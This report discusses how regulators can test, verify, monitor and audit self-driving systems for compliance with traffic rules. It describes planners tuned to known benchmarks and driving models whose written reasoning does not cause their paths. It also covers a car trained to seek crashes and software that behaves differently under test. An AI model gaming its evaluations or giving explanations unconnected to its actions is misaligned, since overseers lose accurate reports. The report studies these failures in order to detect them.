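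A monitor in the car's boot received the positions of the real car and the virtual traffic during the test. It compared the car's path with requirements that the team had derived from Chinese law using its language-model method, and flagged violations. Experts reviewed the results and confirmed they were accurate.

More than half of the 20 systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic going straight on at junctions without lights, and pedestrians on marked crossings. Seventeen (85%) broke lane-marking rules by crossing double solid yellow lines, changing lanes across solid white lines, or driving for too long on dashed ones.

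These figures count the systems that broke the rule at least once, so they don't measure how often each system broke it. If all 15 scenarios presented a reason to cross a line, a system that did so only one time in eight would still have an 87% chance of at least one violation. The result therefore fits systems that break the rule occasionally as well as systems that break it nearly every time. The scenarios were also meant to provoke violations, so the rates in ordinary traffic are probably lower. We don't know how human drivers would have done on the same course, although the researchers chose situations that people find difficult.

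The systems were competition entries, so the trial is not evidence about any robotaxi or car on sale. The 17 research teams built cars that could drive on a real road but did not reliably obey lane markings. Jian and colleagues suggest that many systems treat other road users only as physical objects and do not represent who has priority. This is plausible, but the monitor recorded only paths, and a car that correctly represented who had priority but braked too late could have produced the same paths.

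The method also does not test whether the car can detect pedestrians. A camera cannot see a virtual pedestrian, so the organisers have to insert the pedestrian into the car's data. A system that often misses real children in the road could therefore do well in such a test. The monitor could also miss violations if the language model left out a rule.

### When developers know the scenarios

A developer that knows the test can train for it, and Smirnova and colleagues measured the effect. Eight standard planners, the programs that choose a car's path, passed between 2.9% and 9.0% of the tests. These low scores are unsurprising, because none of the planners had explicit access to the traffic rules. The researchers then gave one planner, PlanT-2, information about the signs and trained it on more than 29,000 successful drives through the same types of scenario. Its score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%,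 and it obeyed the sign in 96.6% of tests.

The test maps were different from the training maps, so PlanT-2 could not have memorised them. But it might have learned to recognise the type of scenario instead of obeying the sign. The researchers therefore repeated 580 tests with the signs still standing but without giving the planner their types. Compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%, so the planner did depend on the sign information. At the pedestrian crossing, however, compliance stayed at 100% because the road markings and the pedestrians gave the planner enough information.

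Training for the test was therefore legitimate in this case, since the planner learned something a regulator would want it to learn. The planner may still fail to apply what it learned in situations the test leaves out. For example, each scenario targets a single rule, while real junctions often involve several. When *DriveCombo* (2026) combined rules on fifteen short routes, the driving scores of two end-to-end systems fell from 45.81 to 27.59 and from 42.35 to 26.68. These scores also cover aims other than legality, so the drop does not measure how many more rules the systems broke.

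Bench2Drive, the usual benchmark for end-to-end research systems, consists of 220 routes that every developer knows, so researchers can tune their software to the routes even without training on them. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) raises a related problem with Bench2Drive's comfort score, which uses thresholds from other benchmarks. The paper points out that earlier researchers did not examine whether the score still measures what its designers intended. A car that is stuck never brakes sharply, so it may count as comfortable.

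The same thing can happen on real roads. If a developer knows which streets the examiners usually use, its engineers can collect extra data there and correct every mistake they see. An assessor can check for this by comparing the usual route with similar, unannounced streets. Suppose the car commits 2 violations in 400 encounters on the usual route and 12 in 400 on the other streets. If the true rates were equal, a split this favourable to the usual route would occur only about once in 150 comparisons. The assessor should then ignore the result from the usual route, although the difference would not prove bad faith.

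### Secret, randomised and unannounced tests

A regulator can keep its test scenarios secret so that developers can't prepare for them. Using the same secret scenarios for every car also makes the results comparable. But a developer whose car fails will want to see the scenario to fix the fault and dispute the verdict, and it has a fair claim to see it. Once a scenario has been disclosed, the regulator has to replace it, which makes results from before and after the change harder to compare.

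Randomised tests are easier to defend. The regulator publishes the program that generates scenarios but draws the tests only after the developer has submitted its software. Anyone can then repeat a disputed test. Developers will train on the same program, as Smirnova and colleagues did, but this does little harm if the program covers most of what happens on the road. The main drawback is that the regulator must run many tests, because one car may draw harder scenarios than another, and in a small sample this would give the other car an unfair advantage.

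A regulator could also run an automated search against each car. The search adapts to the software, so developers could not practise for a fixed list of tests. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the computing would cost little, at least for software that already runs in an open simulator. Access would cost far more, because the developer would have to supply a working copy of its software and connect it to the regulator's simulator, and commercial systems depend on their own sensors and computers. The number of violations found depends on how long the search runs, so it is a poor basis for ranking companies.

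Unannounced road tests need neither a simulator nor the company's cooperation. An examiner can buy the car from a dealer or book a robotaxi through an ordinary account, so the company does not know which journeys are tests. This works well for rules that apply often. If a car meets a red light every kilometre, a team can observe 300 encounters in a few days. It works badly for stopped school buses, because observing enough of them might take years. An examiner also cannot send a child into the road to test how the car responds.

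The regulator should check common rules with unannounced drives, and use randomised tests and automated searches for rare or dangerous situations. It should then restage a random sample of the simulated passes and failures on a track, to test both the car and the simulator. Developers should receive full recordings of every failure. The regulator can keep the scenarios their cars passed and reuse them after the next update.

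## Mathematical proof and onboard monitors

Tests cover only the situations that someone stages or samples, while a mathematical proof can cover every situation in a precisely described set, including those nobody has tried. One way to use proof on a learned driving system is to prove something about the neural network itself. The other is to leave the network unproved and add a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the car's plans or behaviour while it drives. Some monitors only record violations, as the one in the Chinese competition did, but others can block a plan and substitute a safer one.

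### Proving a property of a network

A network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the output must meet. It either finds an input in the set that breaks the condition, called a counterexample, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 13 verifiers worked on the same problems.

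Neural networks are hard to verify because their neurons switch on and off. In the most common design, a neuron is either on, passing along a positive value, or off, outputting zero. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, far too many to check one by one. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by calculating limits on each neuron's output.

Suppose a network has one input, *x*, between −1 and 1, and adds the outputs of two neurons. The first outputs *x* when *x* is positive, the second outputs −*x* when *x* is negative, and each otherwise outputs 0. The verifier has to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output can be anything from 0 to 1, so bounding the two separately only proves that the sum is at most 2. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. When *x* is positive, the second neuron outputs 0, and when *x* is negative, the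 first does, so the sum is at most 1 in both cases. One split was enough here, but each further split can double the number of cases.

No shortcut is likely to remove this difficulty for every network. Katz and others proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this kind, making it one of a large family of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. Some networks in the contest each encode a logic puzzle made of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the output reaches 1 only if some choice of true and false satisfies all the conditions. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

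### What current verifiers can handle

The largest network in the contest, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but some of the 18 problems about it allow only one pixel to change. The three networks that recognise traffic signs have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters and take images 30 to 64 pixels wide. Verifiers can also handle small transformers, the design behind language models. The two in the contest have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

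In the traffic-sign problems, the task is to determine whether the network still recognises a sign if every pixel changes slightly. A proof would cover a vast number of similar images, but the problems start from only three photographs per network. Snow on a sign or a different camera angle changes the pixels far more than these problems allow.

Even for tiny changes, the proofs cover only some images. Ladner and colleagues report on a network trained to be easy to verify. It classified 84% of small test images correctly, and the best verifier could prove that 66% would still be classified correctly after tiny changes. For another 7%, the verifier had no answer after 1,000 seconds per image.

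A regulator would like a proof that the car stops for every stopped school bus. Even a faster tool would need a definition of every image that shows one, and nobody knows how to write that as a condition on pixels. Rules are much easier to state for ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, because the networks' five inputs are physical quantities that describe the aircraft. The first attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days per problem, and some never finished. The contest now allows about two minutes per problem.

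One set of contest problems partly gets around the lack of a definition. A first network turns a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings into a picture of a vehicle ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the true value for every input in a range. The property being checked is about distances instead of pixels, but it covers only pictures the first network can generate.

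An assessor also has to trust the verifier. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and some of its problems exist only to expose faulty tools. Verifiers often assume exact arithmetic, while the computer in a car rounds its numbers, so a property that barely holds in the proof may fail in the vehicle. An AI coding tool wrote most of the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. Since a new verifier now takes so little effort to write, an assessor could reasonably require two independent ones to give the same result.

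For these reasons, network verification is useful today for small components with measurable inputs, such as a controller that sets the following distance. It cannot yet show that an end-to-end system obeys a traffic rule.

### Checking each plan before the car follows it

The second strategy places no requirements on the network. Althoff and Dolan tested an early version on a real car in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014). *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek and others, 2020) extended the approach to arbitrary urban traffic. The extended version aims for "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else behaves lawfully.

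Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* describes the check in detail. The planner, which may be a neural network, first proposes a path. The monitor then calculates everywhere each other road user could lawfully be at each future moment. If a car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s², it will be between 7.5 and 12.5 m further on after one second. After two seconds the range is 10 to 30 m, although the speed limit may reduce the upper figure.

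Next, the monitor finds the last moment at which the car could still leave the proposed path and avoid all these regions. Suppose a car moving at 10 m/s towards an obstacle 50 m away needs 0.3 seconds to react and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs 15.5 m to stop, so it can follow almost any plan for about 3.4 seconds. The monitor calculates a fallback that starts at that last moment and brakes if braking is enough, or otherwise swerves into a free lane. The fallback must end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a permitted place.

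The car may follow a new plan only if the monitor has found a fallback for it. Otherwise, the car continues with the last approved plan, including the fallback at its end. The proof is by induction. The car starts out stationary, which is a safe state. In every later cycle, it either receives a new plan with a safe fallback or keeps the old one, so it always has a safe fallback. The proof doesn't depend on how good the planner is.

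Pek and Althoff demonstrated this with a BMW and a deliberately bad planner, which chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. The planner drove the car towards a foam dummy without reacting to it, and the fallback stopped the car just in front of the dummy. The researchers ran 127 driving experiments without a collision, at up to 54 km/h and with some of the other road users simulated.

A monitor that intervened constantly would be useless in traffic, so the researchers also applied theirs to recordings of a human driving 17 km into Munich. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks would have triggered the fallback. Going by their percentages, 47 of these were justified. In 26 cases the driver was too close to the car in front, in 18 the sensor data were too uncertain, and in 3 a pedestrian suddenly entered the road. The other 54 were false alarms, 33 of them because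 the monitor lacked information about who had right of way. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%.

### Filtering a language model's decisions

The proof by Pek and Althoff concerns collisions, so a car that passes the check could still run a red light at an empty junction unless someone added that rule. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) adds three formalised German rules on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed limits. It uses "legal safety" more broadly, to mean that the car cannot cause any violation of the rules. An assessor who reads that a system is "legally safe" should therefore ask which definition the developer used.

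In SanDRA, a language model reads a description of the traffic and ranks three actions, such as "decelerate and stay in lane". A monitor translates each action into temporal logic, adds the traffic rules, and calculates which positions and speeds the car could reach while satisfying both the action and the rules. If no such position and speed is reachable at some point in the next few seconds, the monitor rejects the action and tries the next one. If all three fail, the car carries out a fallback.

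In one example, the researchers told GPT-4o to "drive faster" as the car approached a junction. The model's first two suggestions both involved moving into the right-hand lane and would have led to a collision. The third, slowing down in the same lane, avoided one. When the researchers added the three traffic rules, the third suggestion also failed, because the car was already too close to the vehicle ahead to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly. The fallback then stopped the car.

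The researchers also ran short motorway simulations of 30 steps each. The table shows the results for dense traffic on four lanes. DiLu is an earlier system that relies on a language model without such a monitor. "Likely" means that the monitor predicted only the most probable movement of other cars, and "all" means that it predicted every movement the model allows.

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps without a collision or rule violation | Distance travelled |
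|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53% | 8.0 of 30 | 95 m |
| SanDRA, likely movements, no traffic rules | 73% | 10.9 of 30 | 94 m |
| SanDRA, likely movements, traffic rules | 97% | 19.9 of 30 | 68 m |
| SanDRA, all movements, no traffic rules | 100% | 14.1 of 30 | 89 m |
| SanDRA, all movements, traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 of 30 | 70 m |

The strictest version had no collisions, but it broke at least one of the three rules in almost a third of the steps, partly because most simulations began with the car too close to the one in front. The car also used its fallback in about a quarter of the steps, which made it slower.

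To save time, the monitor uses a simplified model of the car and calculates a region that is slightly too large. An empty region therefore proves that the action is impossible, but a real car may be unable to reach a region that isn't empty. Because the check can only rule out bad actions, the guarantee of safety comes from the fallback, and Lin and colleagues state that this guarantee depends on how accurately the monitor predicts other road users. The perfect collision record is a test result from 30 starting scenes, each run three times.

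### What the Autoware proof covers

Autoware is an open-source driving platform. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) examined its controller, which turns a planned path into steering and acceleration. The controller is hand-written, so the findings don't apply directly to neural networks, but they show how much a verified model can differ from the software on the road.

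The real controller was too complicated to prove correct, so Ishii used a simpler model of a vehicle heading for a target point. A proof program, KeYmaera X, confirmed two properties of the model. The vehicle always stays within a narrow band around the arc to the target, and if it reaches the target, it does so at an acceptable speed. It can also reach the target from any state in which it is moving and the target is still ahead. Both proofs assume limits on acceleration, a maximum time between control steps, and a target that the vehicle can reach from where it starts.

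Ishii then checked whether the real software met these assumptions, using recordings of simulated drives through a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. With a tolerance of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, the software met every assumption and reached the target in 84% of the recorded sections. In a more realistic simulator, the figure was 77%. Whenever the software met every assumption, it reached the target, which is good evidence that the model describes it fairly. In the remaining 16% and 23% of sections, at least one assumption failed, so the proof did not apply. Another problem was that 7 of 163 drives in the first simulator and 19 in the second produced no recordings, because planning or control had failed.

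The proof also doesn't cover collisions, which Ishii leaves to later work. A controller that follows the planner's path to within 20 cm is working correctly even if that path takes the car through a red light.

### A monitor knows only what the car perceives

The main objection to all of these proofs is that they start from a description of the scene that may be wrong. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view, but the tests of pedestrian detectors showed that they sometimes miss people in plain sight.

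In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) simulated a robot that tries to keep people from falling into a hole. They proved that if the robot believes a person is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, it will never come to believe that the person has fallen in. The formula refers only to the robot's beliefs, so a robot that never noticed the person would also satisfy it.

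For a driving system, the effect is easy to calculate. Let *m* be the share of encounters in which the monitor misses the fact that triggers a rule, and *q* the share of those misses in which the planner also breaks the rule. If the monitor is otherwise perfect,

violation rate = m × q

Suppose the monitor misses a school bus's extended stop arm in 1 of 1,000 encounters. If the planner relies on the same detector, it will usually drive on, so *q* is close to 1 and the violation rate is up to 1 in 1,000. The earlier example's fleet of 10,000 robotaxis meets 1,000 stopped buses a day, so it could pass one illegally every day even though every proof about its monitor is correct. If the planner processes the images separately and still stops in nine out of ten of these cases, the rate falls to one every ten days.

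Giving the monitor its own sensors reduces missed detections, but by less if the sensors can fail for the same reason. If a camera misses 1 stop arm in 1,000 and a lidar misses 1 in 100, and the misses are independent, both fail in only 1 encounter in 100,000. But a parked lorry can block both. If shared causes like this account for one in ten camera misses, both sensors fail in about 1 encounter in 9,000, roughly eleven times as often. Lidar also helps less with red lights and temporary signs, which must be recognised by colour or writing, because it mainly measures shape and distance. And if the car brakes whenever either sensor reports a stop arm, it will also brake for the false alarms of both.

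Another response is to measure the detector's error and account for it in the check. Manas and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which a detector reports a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 99.9%. The monitor could then treat the arm as extended whenever "extended" is in the set. The guarantee is an average over scenes like those used to calibrate the detector, so it may not hold in new conditions, such as snow if the calibration scenes had none.

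Perception is easier to measure than driving. A developer can run a new detector on old recordings, because the detector's output does not change what the camera saw. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 recorded stop arms without a miss would rule out miss rates above 1 in 1,000. The recordings must not come only from moments when the software noticed a bus, because that would exclude the misses the test is meant to find. An assessor could instead use school bus timetables to find the relevant video.

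### When other people don't behave as assumed

A monitor also needs assumptions about what other people will do. In the BMW experiments, the monitor used a maximum pedestrian speed of 2 m/s. A child running at 4 m/s from 4 m to the side would reach the car's path in one second, but the monitor would calculate at least two. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 14 m in that one-second difference.

The check also ignores cars behind in the same lane, because the law requires them to keep their distance. But more than a third of the vehicles in the German motorway recordings did not, and a sudden fallback in front of one of them could cause a crash.

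Pek and Althoff reply that if a collision still occurs, the developer can prove that someone else broke the rules. Such a proof matters for liability but does little to protect the child, and a court may well expect a driver to allow for foreseeable carelessness. Their prediction method also adjusts once it detects someone breaking the rules, but this helps only if there is still time to react.

The monitor needs some assumptions about how other road users will behave. If it had to allow for any oncoming car swerving across the centre line at any moment, it would find no safe plan on an ordinary two-lane road. How much misbehaviour the car must be prepared for is a policy choice, like the braking rate in the distance rule, and a regulator should make it. For example, the regulator could require the monitor to allow for faster pedestrians near schools and accept that cars will drive more slowly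 there.

The car can also check the assumptions afterwards. Its software can log each time a road user leaves the region the monitor predicted. It can also log when an object first appears 10 m ahead although the view was clear for 60 m, which suggests a late detection. These logs would show how often the proof did not apply, including the many times when no collision followed.

### What a regulator could require and inspect

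A regulator that is offered a proof should ask for the exact statement proved, with every assumption given as a number, such as the maximum pedestrian speed and the minimum braking strength. It can then rerun the proof itself, as anyone can with Ishii's published scripts. This is realistic for a monitor but not for an end-to-end network, because engineers can keep a monitor small and write it by hand. Waymo's AI-based onboard layer would be harder to inspect.

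The regulator should also test whether the monitor can always overrule the planner. It could replace the planner with one designed to break the rules, as Pek and Althoff did, and check whether any unlawful plan gets past the monitor. To measure *q*, it could delete the stop arm from the monitor's input in a simulator and count how often the planner stops anyway.

Developers may be reluctant to disclose their software, but compliance with some rules could be checked without it. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, built a separate adviser containing 313 rules based on the UK Highway Code. The car reports its beliefs and intentions, for example that visibility is seriously reduced, and the adviser returns the advice that the headlights must be on and the fog lights should be. An outside body can compare the car's actions with this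 advice without seeing any source code. The researchers assume that the car reports its beliefs truthfully, but they cite the Volkswagen case as a reason a regulator cannot always assume this. A regulator could guard against false reports by keeping a random sample of raw sensor recordings and having people check what the car should have believed.

The logs should record the car's beliefs separately from its decisions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) points out that a car may speed because it has the wrong speed limit, or because it has judged speeding to be the best way to avoid an accident. A wrong speed limit calls for a better map or sign detector, while a choice to speed calls for a decision about whether the law allows the exception.

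A proof about a monitor, unlike a test record, still holds in full after the developer retrains the planner, as long as the monitor and its inputs are unchanged. If the monitor relies on the same network as the planner to perceive the scene, retraining changes the monitor's inputs too, and the regulator should require the developer to measure miss rates again before deploying the update on the road.

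## Explanations, reconstructions and access to the model

A test or a monitor can show that a car broke a rule, but usually not why. Knowing why a car behaves as it does helps an assessor predict what it will do elsewhere. For example, a car that stops for school buses in tests may only have learned to copy the cars around it, in which case it may not stop when it is alone. After a crash, the reason for the car's behavior also affects what the developer has to fix and how seriously a court treats the fault.

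An assessor can look for the reason behind a driving decision in three ways. Some driving models write an explanation while they drive, which the assessor can read. An investigator can also take a recorded decision, change one fact about the situation and compute whether the decision changes. Researchers can also inspect the activity inside the network.

### Written reasoning beside a path

A vision-language-action model combines a language model with a driving planner. It uses camera images and the car's recent motion to produce a planned path and a short text, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is about to cross". The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a family of these models called Alpamayo. In August 2026 it released Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis, under a licence that allows commercial use. TMTPost's Chinese news report *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署* lists a path,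 a chain of reasoning and a driving intention among the model's outputs, and says they help developers verify how the system decides.

Such text would let an assessor search a year of driving for every time it cited a green light as the reason for crossing a junction. But the text is evidence of why the car crossed only if the reasoning in it influenced the car's path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which an outsider can judge from recorded texts and actions, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the reasoning to cause the action. If the text mentions a red light and the car stops, the text matches the action, but the model may have stopped because the car ahead did.

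The way developers train these models makes such a gap likely. For *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several models on about 50,000 samples of recorded driving. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each sample after receiving the path the human driver went on to take. A model trained on this data learns to write plausible justifications and to reproduce human paths, but nothing in the training forces the path to depend on the justification.

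### Does the reasoning affect the path?

Song and colleagues tested this by removing or replacing parts of what the model uses. The score in the table, out of 100, measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's over the next three seconds.

| What the model had | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, the car's motion and route, and its own reasoning | 92.56 |
| The same, but trained without reasoning | 92.58 |
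| No images and no reasoning | 92.92 |
| Reasoning with a contradictory driving decision inserted | 92.39 |
| Images and reasoning, but no motion or route | 54.56 |

The reasoning and the images made almost no difference. The model mostly continued the car's recent motion. In another test, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of that motion. In every sample they inspected, the model still wrote correct reasoning for the scene but planned a path in the opposite direction. For instance, it wrote reasoning for a left turn but planned a path to the right.

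The benchmark accounts for part of this result. Most cars continue much as before for three seconds, so even a model without images scores well, and an average can hide the few cases in which reasoning mattered. However, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar result for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. When researchers inserted reasoning that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene, the model's path stayed nearly the same. They found no measurable influence of the reasoning on Alpamayo 1.5 in any configuration, and a small influence on a second model, OpenREAD, only after removing the images.

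Therefore, nobody should treat the text these models produce as the reason for what they did. Newer models may do better, but improving the driving does not automatically improve the explanations. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites a human evaluation of Alpamayo models in which reinforcement learning often improved the paths while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

An assessor can ask the developer to test the link between the model's stated reasoning and the path it chooses. One test replaces the text and checks whether the path changes, as in the experiments above. Another, used in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), removes an object mentioned in the text from the image and runs the model again. If the text gives a pedestrian as the reason for the path, and removing her changes neither the text nor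 the path, the explanation is worthless as evidence. If both change, the pedestrian did affect the path, but the text may still not have influenced it.

The tests have to use the version of the model that runs in the car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) explains that onboard computers limit how large and slow a reasoning model can be. A smaller model may connect its text and its path differently from the larger model it came from.

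Even unfaithful text can help detect errors. *Drive the Thoughts* proposes comparing the text with the path while the car drives. If the text describes yielding to a pedestrian but the path has the car accelerating towards her, at least one of them is wrong, and the software can save the moment for review. An assessor learns much less when the two agree.

### Changing one fact about a crash

An investigator who has the driving software can examine it directly instead of relying on the text it produces. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool called soid that answers counterfactual questions about what a program would have done if the facts had been different.

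In the main example, a self-driving car without the right of way approaches a junction, and its log shows another car coming from the left with its right turn signal on. The self-driving car drives in, the other car goes straight on, and they collide. The log is consistent with three kinds of driver: a reasonable one who thought the signal meant the other car would turn off, an impatient one who ignored the danger, and one who wanted to cause a crash, perhaps for insurance fraud.

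The investigator picks the critical moment in the log, and soid describes that moment as a list of equations, such as the other car's position being 1.376 and its signal being "right". The investigator then loosens one equation, for example by allowing any signal. Next, soid works through every path the driving code could take under these conditions and turns them into a logical formula. A solver then either finds an allowed situation that would have made the car wait or proves that there is none.

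The researchers tried this on three versions of a simulated car. All three used the same code but were trained with different rewards. The standard version was rewarded for speed and heavily penalized for crashes, the impatient version was rewarded only for speed, and the pathological version was rewarded mainly for crashing.

| Version | Did it drive in? | Could it have waited if the signal had been different? | Could it have waited if the other car's position had also been different? |
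|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impatient | Yes | No | No |
| Pathological | Yes | No | Yes |

The signal mattered only to the standard version, which supports the innocent explanation. The impatient version would have driven in regardless of the other car's signal, or its position within the range tested. The pathological version ignored the signal but would have waited when the other car was in certain positions, which fits a car looking for a chance to crash. Each question about the signal took about 8 seconds to answer, and each question about position took two to five minutes.

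The three answers in the last row could also come from a car that has no tendency to cause crashes, if it does not rely on turn signals but waits whenever another car is too close. The researchers knew how they had trained each version, but an investigator who did not would have to ask further questions about exactly where the car waits.

The tool's answer covers every value in the chosen range, including positions between those a tester would try in ordinary simulator reruns. The tool also examines the whole program, not only its learned part. In the researchers' second example, a program passes a patient's weight in pounds and height in inches to a model that expects metric units. The model is correct, but the program misjudges the patient's risk. A driving system that mixed up miles and kilometres per hour could fail in the same way, and inspecting its neural network alone would miss the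 fault.

This version of soid needs the source code, truthful logs and a program that always gives the same output for the same input. It does not support deep neural networks, which rules out practically every end-to-end system. Tools that verify neural networks might eventually fill this gap, but they cannot yet handle networks as large as those in end-to-end systems. For now, an investigator would have to edit the recorded sensor data, for example by removing a turn signal from the video, and run the same software on it again. If the decision changes in even one rerun, the edit mattered, but getting the same decision in a hundred reruns would not prove that the signal could never have mattered.

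### Looking inside the network

Inspecting a network directly is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first one's internal activity as a combination of features, only some of which are active at any moment. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing, such as a car close ahead. Researchers look at the scenes that activate a feature most to learn what it represents, and change its strength to see how it affects the driving plan.

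*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) applied this method to two research planners. One of them, GTRS, gives each possible path separate scores for collisions, progress, traffic lights and other criteria. A feature for a close car ahead influenced the traffic-light score. Cars often queue at junctions and red lights, so the planner had apparently learned to treat a close car ahead as a sign of a red light. A shortcut like this could make a car run a red light on an empty road, although the study did not measure whether GTRS does.

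The other planner, iPad, received images from a rear camera, but removing them did not change its internal features. An assessor would want to know this before accepting a rear camera as evidence that a car accounts for traffic behind it.

Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three of the 256 features they found in GTRS. The planner's overall driving score rose from 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.52 for the original planner without the autoencoder. The car stayed on the drivable part of the road more often but made less progress. These changes are good evidence that the three features affected the driving. The traffic-light score hardly changed, so the planner did not become noticeably more lawful at lights.

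In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) searched a small, single-camera planner for features that respond to traffic lights and signs. They edited images so that a green light became red or a stop sign appeared. In one example, the red light strongly activated a few features, and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping.

The researchers then strengthened individual features without changing the image. If a feature that responds to red lights also causes braking, strengthening it should make the planner brake harder. The effect was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the image and its effect on braking was only 0.172, so the response explained about 3% of the variation in that effect. An assessor who finds a "red light feature"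 in a network has therefore not shown that the feature makes the car stop.

At present, interpretability is more useful for choosing tests than for replacing them. The GTRS result, for example, suggests staging a red light with no car ahead, and a green light with a stationary car ahead. A regulator would learn more about the car's compliance from its behaviour in those two tests than from a list of features.

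### How much access an assessor needs

What an assessor can find out depends on what the developer hands over.

| Access | What it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: inputs and outputs only | Choosing situations and recording what the car does | Why the car did it |
| White-box: also weights and internal activity | Inspecting features and using the network's own calculations to search for failures | What the developer rewarded, and what it knew |
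| Training data and company records | Counting the stopped school buses in the data, and reading the penalties for illegal manoeuvres and the results of internal tests | How the finished system behaves on the road |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works for any design and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper adds that AI systems suit these audits because auditors can easily query them repeatedly, and the outputs match how the system would behave in practice. This reasoning applies less well to cars, because an assessor needs a road, a track or a realistic simulator for each query, and the Volkswagen case showed that a car's software can behave differently during a test.

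Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access. With white-box access, auditors can search for failures more effectively, interpret the model more thoroughly and train it further to see what behaviour emerges. They can also choose better tests if they have access to documents, data and internal test results.

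There is a strong case for using white-box access to find rare failures. Suppose a car fails to brake only for a certain combination of low sun, wet road and white van, which occurs in one scene in a million. An assessor who tries 10,000 random scenes has a 99% chance of missing it. With the model's weights, a program can calculate which small change to a scene would most reduce the braking, make that change and repeat. Unlike random testing, this search is directed towards failures, though it may still miss this one.

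NVIDIA published the weights of Alpamayo 1 and the code to run it, but not its 80,000 hours of training data or its training recipe, according to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026). Outsiders can therefore test how the model responds to a school bus, but cannot count the school buses in its training data. KE:SAI released a much smaller driving model with its full recipe and a log of more than 50 experiments, including the failed ones. Training it takes less than a day on one machine with eight processors, so an assessor could remove one type of scene from the data, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing the same for a large commercial system would be far more expensive.

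### Trade secrets and security

Developers have two serious objections to sharing training data and model weights. The data and weights cost a great deal to produce, and a leaked copy would save a competitor much of that expense. A thief could also use the weights to search for a sticker or pattern that makes cars fail to stop at a stop sign.

These are good reasons to control access but not to refuse it, because an assessor can examine a model without taking a copy. In a secure inspection, the assessor's staff work at the developer's premises or on a locked-down computer, run their own analysis programs and leave with only the agreed results. Casper and colleagues recommend combining technical, physical and legal safeguards to keep the security risk small.

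The assessor also has to know that the inspected model is the one in the cars. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights, can help because changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. The developer registers the fingerprint before release, the car stores the fingerprint of its model with every log, and the assessor computes the fingerprint of the inspected model. If all three match, the model is the same, provided that the car's computer reported its fingerprint correctly.

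A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust that report. The developer can use one to prove, without revealing the weights, that the model with the registered fingerprint turns a given set of sensor data into a given path. If the car took a different path, either something other than the registered model was driving or the recording is wrong. Judson and colleagues point to related methods, verifiable computation and tamper-evident logging, as protection against a defeat device that an investigator would otherwise never see.

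A proof that a particular model produced a path does not show whether the path was lawful or the sensor data were genuine. Producing such a proof for a large network also takes far more computing than running the network. For now, these proofs are better suited to a few disputed seconds before a crash than to entire journeys.

### The Trivago case

A court can sometimes reach a finding about an opaque system with only partial access to it. In January 2020, the Federal Court of Australia found that the hotel comparison site Trivago had misled consumers by claiming to help them find the cheapest rates. The site's ranking algorithm gave significant weight to which booking site paid Trivago the highest fee per click, according to *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*, a statement by the ACCC, the competition regulator that brought the case. Trivago lost its appeal,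 and in 2022 the court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million.

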